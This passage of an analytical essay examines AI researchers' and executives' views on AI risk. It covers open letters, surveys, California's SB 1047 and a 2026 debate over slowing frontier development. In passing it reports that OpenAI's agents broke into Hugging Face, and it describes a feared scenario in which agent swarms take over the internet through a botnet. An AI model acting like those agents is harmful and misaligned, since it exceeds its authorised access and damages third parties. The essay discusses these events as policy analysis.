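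Delaying the sale is a poor test of sincerity, because Anthropic could do it without making any model safer, and someone who believes that careful labs must stay at the frontier would want the money. Karpf has a stronger point about enforcement. Amodei compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but bank supervisors are effective because governments can punish banks that ignore them.

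The accusation of capture fits some letters better than others. One letter called for a halt at the level of GPT-4, which would have held back OpenAI, the leading company, and given others time to catch up. Musk signed it in the same month that he incorporated xAI, a competitor. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, and Altman complained that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later all three signed the extinction statement, which did not commit them to any action.

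That sequence looks self-interested, but the three executives may also have sincerely believed that AI was dangerous and that a six-month pause was the wrong response. Several people who did sign the pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec much the same thing. An observer can't tell from the signatures alone which explanation is right.

Defenders of the letters reply that most signatories are not chief executives. Andrew Barto, a retired professor with no frontier lab to promote, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Academics can gain grants and publicity from alarm about AI, but most gain nothing when a rule burdens a lab's competitors. Regulatory capture therefore does little to explain their signatures, though it could still explain why a company endorses a text that academics have made respectable.

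Employees' signatures are harder to interpret because many employees own shares. They benefit if talk of danger raises their company's value, but a real slowdown could cost them a great deal. *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for preparations, so they could sign it without accepting that cost. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also had their employers' public support. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the saved list, almost a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention online.

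Signing probably carried more risk at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in a post the same day that the focus on AI doom and centralised control was the greater danger, according to Huxiu. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed, along with 61 other Meta employees on the saved list. Their signatures are better evidence of sincerity than the much longer list from Anthropic, and would be better still if we knew that they signed after learning Zuckerberg's opinion.

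In February 2026, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed an earlier letter calling for limits on military uses of AI, a position their companies had not adopted. The letter supported Anthropic in its dispute with the US government. *Pacing the Frontier* attracted about eight times as many signatures at OpenAI. The difference may reflect OpenAI's endorsement of the later letter, the letters' different subjects or how long each had been open, so it doesn't prove that employees sign only when it is safe.

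Comparing people whose incentives differ would give better evidence about motives. If money drives the warnings, employees with large shareholdings should sign more often than colleagues in similar jobs with small ones, and people who leave and sell their shares should become less worried. If the fear is real, they should keep issuing warnings after selling all their shares. Board minutes or internal emails released in a lawsuit could also show whether executives describe the danger to one another as they do to the public.

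Another test of a lab's sincerity is whether it supports rules that would hurt it. A lab that wanted to shape regulation to its own advantage would prefer fixed costs that a large company could easily absorb. One that feared its own technology should accept requirements that are strictest for the most capable models, including its own, with penalties that its executives can't negotiate away. Open letters seldom contain enough detail to apply this test, so it works better on a company's position on a particular bill.

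An independent body could also survey every employee of a frontier lab anonymously, with separate questions about the danger, a pause and the size of their shareholding. The results would show what proportion of the staff agree with a letter such as *Pacing the Frontier*, and anonymity would protect people who disagree with their employer in either direction.

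## Whether shared concern extends to shared policy

AI researchers widely agree that society should do more to make AI safe, but they agree less as proposals become more specific. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of the 1,329 people asked wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. The question's examples included work on existential risk, methods for interpreting models, and policies for spreading AI's benefits. Some respondents saw a version that also mentioned measuring bias, with no detectable difference in the answers. Almost any researcher could find something on that list to support, and the question didn't require them to choose which other work should lose funding.

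Grace and colleagues also described the alignment problem and asked how much it mattered. Of those who answered, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

Support for safety research was already high before ChatGPT. In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 68% wanted safety to have a higher priority. In AI Impacts' surveys, the share who wanted this rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, then barely changed in the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

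Zhang and colleagues also asked whom researchers trusted to manage AI in the public interest. Respondents trusted international and scientific organisations most. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to work on military logistics, a difference that a general question about "military AI" would have hidden.

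Grace and colleagues' respondents were split on the pace of AI progress, with 35% preferring it slower and 38% faster. Only 5% chose "much slower" and 16% "much faster", so about 80% wanted the speed of the time or something close to it. They disagreed even though they were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which should have removed the fear of falling behind a rival. Their answers are relative to the speed of 2023, so someone who was content then may want a slowdown now.

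In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that two thirds of researchers thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. A majority said the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open source. Accountability and openness can conflict, because a company that publishes a model can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. Holding the company responsible for all the effects gives it a reason not to publish. The team did not ask researchers whether they would give up accountability or openness if they had to choose, and did not define "open source".

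For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed the public and 1,013 experts in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. It found that 56% of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, close to the public's 58%. But 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, so at least 9% must have held both views. The first question did not name any particular rule, so a person who wanted labels on fake videos and one who wanted licences for powerful models could give the same answer.

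### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener meant to stop the most powerful AI models from causing disasters. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of them.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", or help someone else cause it, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on vital infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents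 within 72 hours, protected whistleblowers, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers who broke the rules.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They thought the next generation of AI could pose severe risks, and pointed out that sandwich shops and hairdressers face more rules than AI developers do. The bill did not require a licence, and the largest companies had already promised to carry out tests similar to those it required. In its supporters' view, the bill would mainly have made those voluntary tests mandatory.

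Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill partly because he did not believe in the danger. He wrote on X that existential risk was an illusion and that the vast majority of researchers dismissed it. The survey by Grace and colleagues had shown a year earlier that he was wrong about researchers' views. Even if he was right about extinction, that would not have settled the case against the bill, because it also covered much smaller harms, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

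Andrew Ng mainly objected to regulating a technology instead of its uses. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot foresee all of these uses, so Ng wanted the law to deal with the blender and the bomb. This approach works well for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, because a regulator can inspect the bank. But someone who secretly uses a model to design a pathogen will ignore rules on uses, and the developer may be the only party that a regulator can reach in time. How much that matters depends on how much a model would help such a person, which is partly a question about risk.

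Fei-Fei Li disagreed less with the bill's supporters about whether AI needed governing. In an opinion article for Fortune, she wrote that the bill was well meant but would harm open models, university research and smaller companies. She therefore argued against Bengio's position mostly by predicting how the law would work.

Part of her prediction about open models was that nobody could guarantee to shut down a model that thousands of strangers had downloaded. Wiener answered this with an amendment that limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. The other part was harder to answer. The original developer would still have had some responsibility if someone else cheaply modified its model and caused a disaster, and modifying a published model can remove its safeguards. A cautious company might therefore have stopped publishing its largest models.

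Two researchers could both expect this and still disagree about the bill. One might regret losing models that outsiders can study and improve, while the other might be relieved that criminals could not download them. Both concerns are common in the field. Most of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues wanted advanced models to be open. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

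The bill would also have affected universities indirectly. No university was likely to spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would not have bound them. But academics often build their experiments on models that large companies give away, and they would have lost access if the companies had stopped doing so. Start-ups faced the same risk because they too depended on larger companies' models, although nearly all of them fell below the threshold.

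People on both sides had something at stake. Meta gave away its own models, Ng invested in AI start-ups, and Li had just founded one. Hinton, Bengio and Russell did not run companies that would have gained from a rival's costs, but all three had staked their reputations on AI being dangerous. None of this shows whether Li's prediction was right.

Executives and staff also took different sides. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs, including the three that opposed the bill, signed a letter supporting it. So a company's position on a bill is a poor guide to what its researchers want, though the letter doesn't show how many of the signatories' colleagues agreed.

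Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a rule based on size would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. The bill never took effect, so nobody found out whether Meta would have withheld its models or whether safety plans would have prevented harm.

In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which drew on the work of the expert group Li helped to lead. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not prohibit them from releasing a dangerous model. Leaving out that prohibition, the most disputed part of SB 1047, made agreement easier. Even people who doubt the danger have little to lose when companies must publish their plans. Those who fear it get information, but no guarantee that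 a company will withhold a dangerous model.

### The dispute over pacing in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed slowing the whole AI industry. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

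His plan had three steps. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors might otherwise be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other labs.

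Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He writes that studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He believes that current models can teach researchers much more, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He could therefore change his position on a slowdown without changing his view of how dangerous advanced AI would eventually be.

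At the end of November, Amodei proposed five elements for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a wider system for pacing the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version on itself, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

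On 16 September the Associated Press published two articles about the reaction to his first essay. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, described a "consensus" among prominent industry leaders that AI's development needed to slow down. On the same day Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, set out who disagreed. Her account also shows how much the supporters differed over who should check the labs:

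| Executive | Company | Coordinated slowdown | Preferred check on the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic | For | Embedded outside evaluators and government regulation |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | For | Independent assessment under national rules |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | For, with details to settle | A standards body, probably funded by industry |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which owns xAI | For | Competitors testing one another's models |
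| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | Embedded evaluators, with many countries and academia involved |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Against | Each company, under threat of liability |
| Jensen Huang | NVIDIA | Against | Each company, under market pressure |

Musk thinks officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model is safe to release, so he would give competitors a week or two to look for problems. Competitors have the skill to find faults and an incentive to report them, but also an incentive to exaggerate them. Hassabis would base oversight on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Nadella objects to leaving control to "a handful of entities". A law creating any one of these systems could lose the support of executives who had all agreed to pacing.

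Altman also insists that pacing does not mean stopping. He expects progress to stay rapid but wants it slower than it could be, and he accepts that safety measures have "significant costs". According to Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, he had called for US regulation and an agreement between the US and China the week before. OpenAI now supports national safety requirements and some state laws, two years after it opposed SB 1047.

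Zuckerberg argues that labs already face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, so each has good reason to move at a safe pace. Liability makes companies careful about harms they can afford to pay for. It works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because shareholders can't lose more than their investment. Meta had also opposed SB 1047, which would have made it easier for California to hold developers to account. Huang told reporters that "we don't need any new laws" because companies already wait until they have a product the market would appreciate. But Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the July break-in, and buyers have little reason to punish a developer for risks that fall on other people.

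### How researchers responded

Amodei and Hassabis were both researchers before they ran companies, but in this dispute they speak for firms with investors and competitors, so their agreement doesn't show what the field thinks. No published survey or joint statement appears to record what academic AI researchers think of Amodei's plan, so we have to rely on what individuals have said about the danger and about slowing down.

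Individual researchers are as divided as the executives. Geoffrey Irving wants a pause and Paul Christiano wants labs to stop working on better algorithms, while Ng and LeCun reject the warnings behind such demands. Sayash Kapoor and his co-authors would rather strengthen society's defences. A government could do that at any pace of development, so their proposal does not clearly belong to either side.

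At the labs, the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatories by 19 September, but signing it did not mean endorsing a particular speed limit. One signatory commented that pacing would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

Some of the most detailed replies came from people who study AI's effects but don't build it. Karpf, a scholar of political communication, shares Amodei's worry about the AI race but disagrees with him, mainly about whom to trust. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and would rather take power away from Amodei than let him set the pace.

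Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so American labs slowing down alone would not have enough time. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

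Amodei and Lifland both believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and that developers should slow down. Much of their disagreement comes from how long they think it would take to make very capable AI reliably safe. American labs might be able to slow down by themselves and stay ahead if it took a year or two, but they could not if it took ten, and a deal with China would then become central to the plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. The criticism is fair because Amodei's whole case against a pause depends on his optimism about making AI safe.

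### From a probability to a policy

People who agree about the risk can want opposite policies. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if development continues at full speed. The first thinks a slowdown would cut this risk by five percentage points. She also sees a 10% chance that a less careful rival would take the lead, which would add ten points to the risk, or one point on average, so she expects the slowdown to lower the risk by four points. If the second shares her other estimates but puts the chance of a rival taking the lead above 50%, he expects the slowdown to raise the risk.

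The second researcher thinks the extra time would remove only a tenth of the risk, or one percentage point. He also sees a 40% chance that the rival would take the lead, and that possibility adds an average of four points. Overall, he expects the same slowdown to raise the risk by three points, so his worry about a catastrophe leads him to oppose it.

Ignoring other drawbacks, the first researcher should support the slowdown if she thinks the initial risk is above 2%, and the second only if he thinks it is above 40%. The medians of 5% and 10% in AI Impacts' survey lie between those thresholds. A legislator could not determine which researcher was right from more precise estimates of those medians. Better evidence on how much safety work could achieve in a year, or how quickly a rival would catch up, would be more useful.

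Support for a slowdown also depends on how much harm people expect a delay to do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he hopes AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Anyone who shares that hope will expect a two-year delay to mean more deaths as well as financial losses. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through hospitals, whatever the labs do, will expect the same delay to do less harm. People can also support a slowdown without fearing extinction, as Gary Marcus did when he signed the 2023 pause letter.

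People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about policy toward China. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 73% of respondents thought the possibility of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. That concern is a reason both to keep democracies ahead and to limit what any government can build. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports. Huang, whose company sells the chips, has opposed him over China all year. Their dispute is partly about whether the controls slow China down or encourage it to build its own chip industry, and expertise in machine learning isn't enough to answer that question.

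Researchers who agree about the risk may also differ in how much they trust government. A researcher may think AI is very dangerous but expect officials to write a bad law, enforce it against the wrong companies, or use their power over AI for their own benefit. Pew found that many experts lacked confidence in the government, which suggests this worry is not rare. The same researcher may trust companies even less, and then she has to decide whether a failure by government or by companies would be worse.

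People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is weak. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it, while regulators usually have to show that an ordinary consumer product is dangerous before they can ban it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence would treat AI like a medicine, while Huang would treat it more like an ordinary product. With current methods, neither developers nor regulators can prove whether a much more capable model would stay under control, so the burden of proof would decide whether a lab could build one.

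Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about the standard of safety developers had to meet, though the public debate was mostly about extinction and open models. An early version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. After companies objected, the legislature changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care" and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. A developer could have met the final standard without being able to show that its model was safe. Hinton, Bengio and Russell could still support the bill as a minimum, but it no longer required the proof of safety that their warnings seem to call for.
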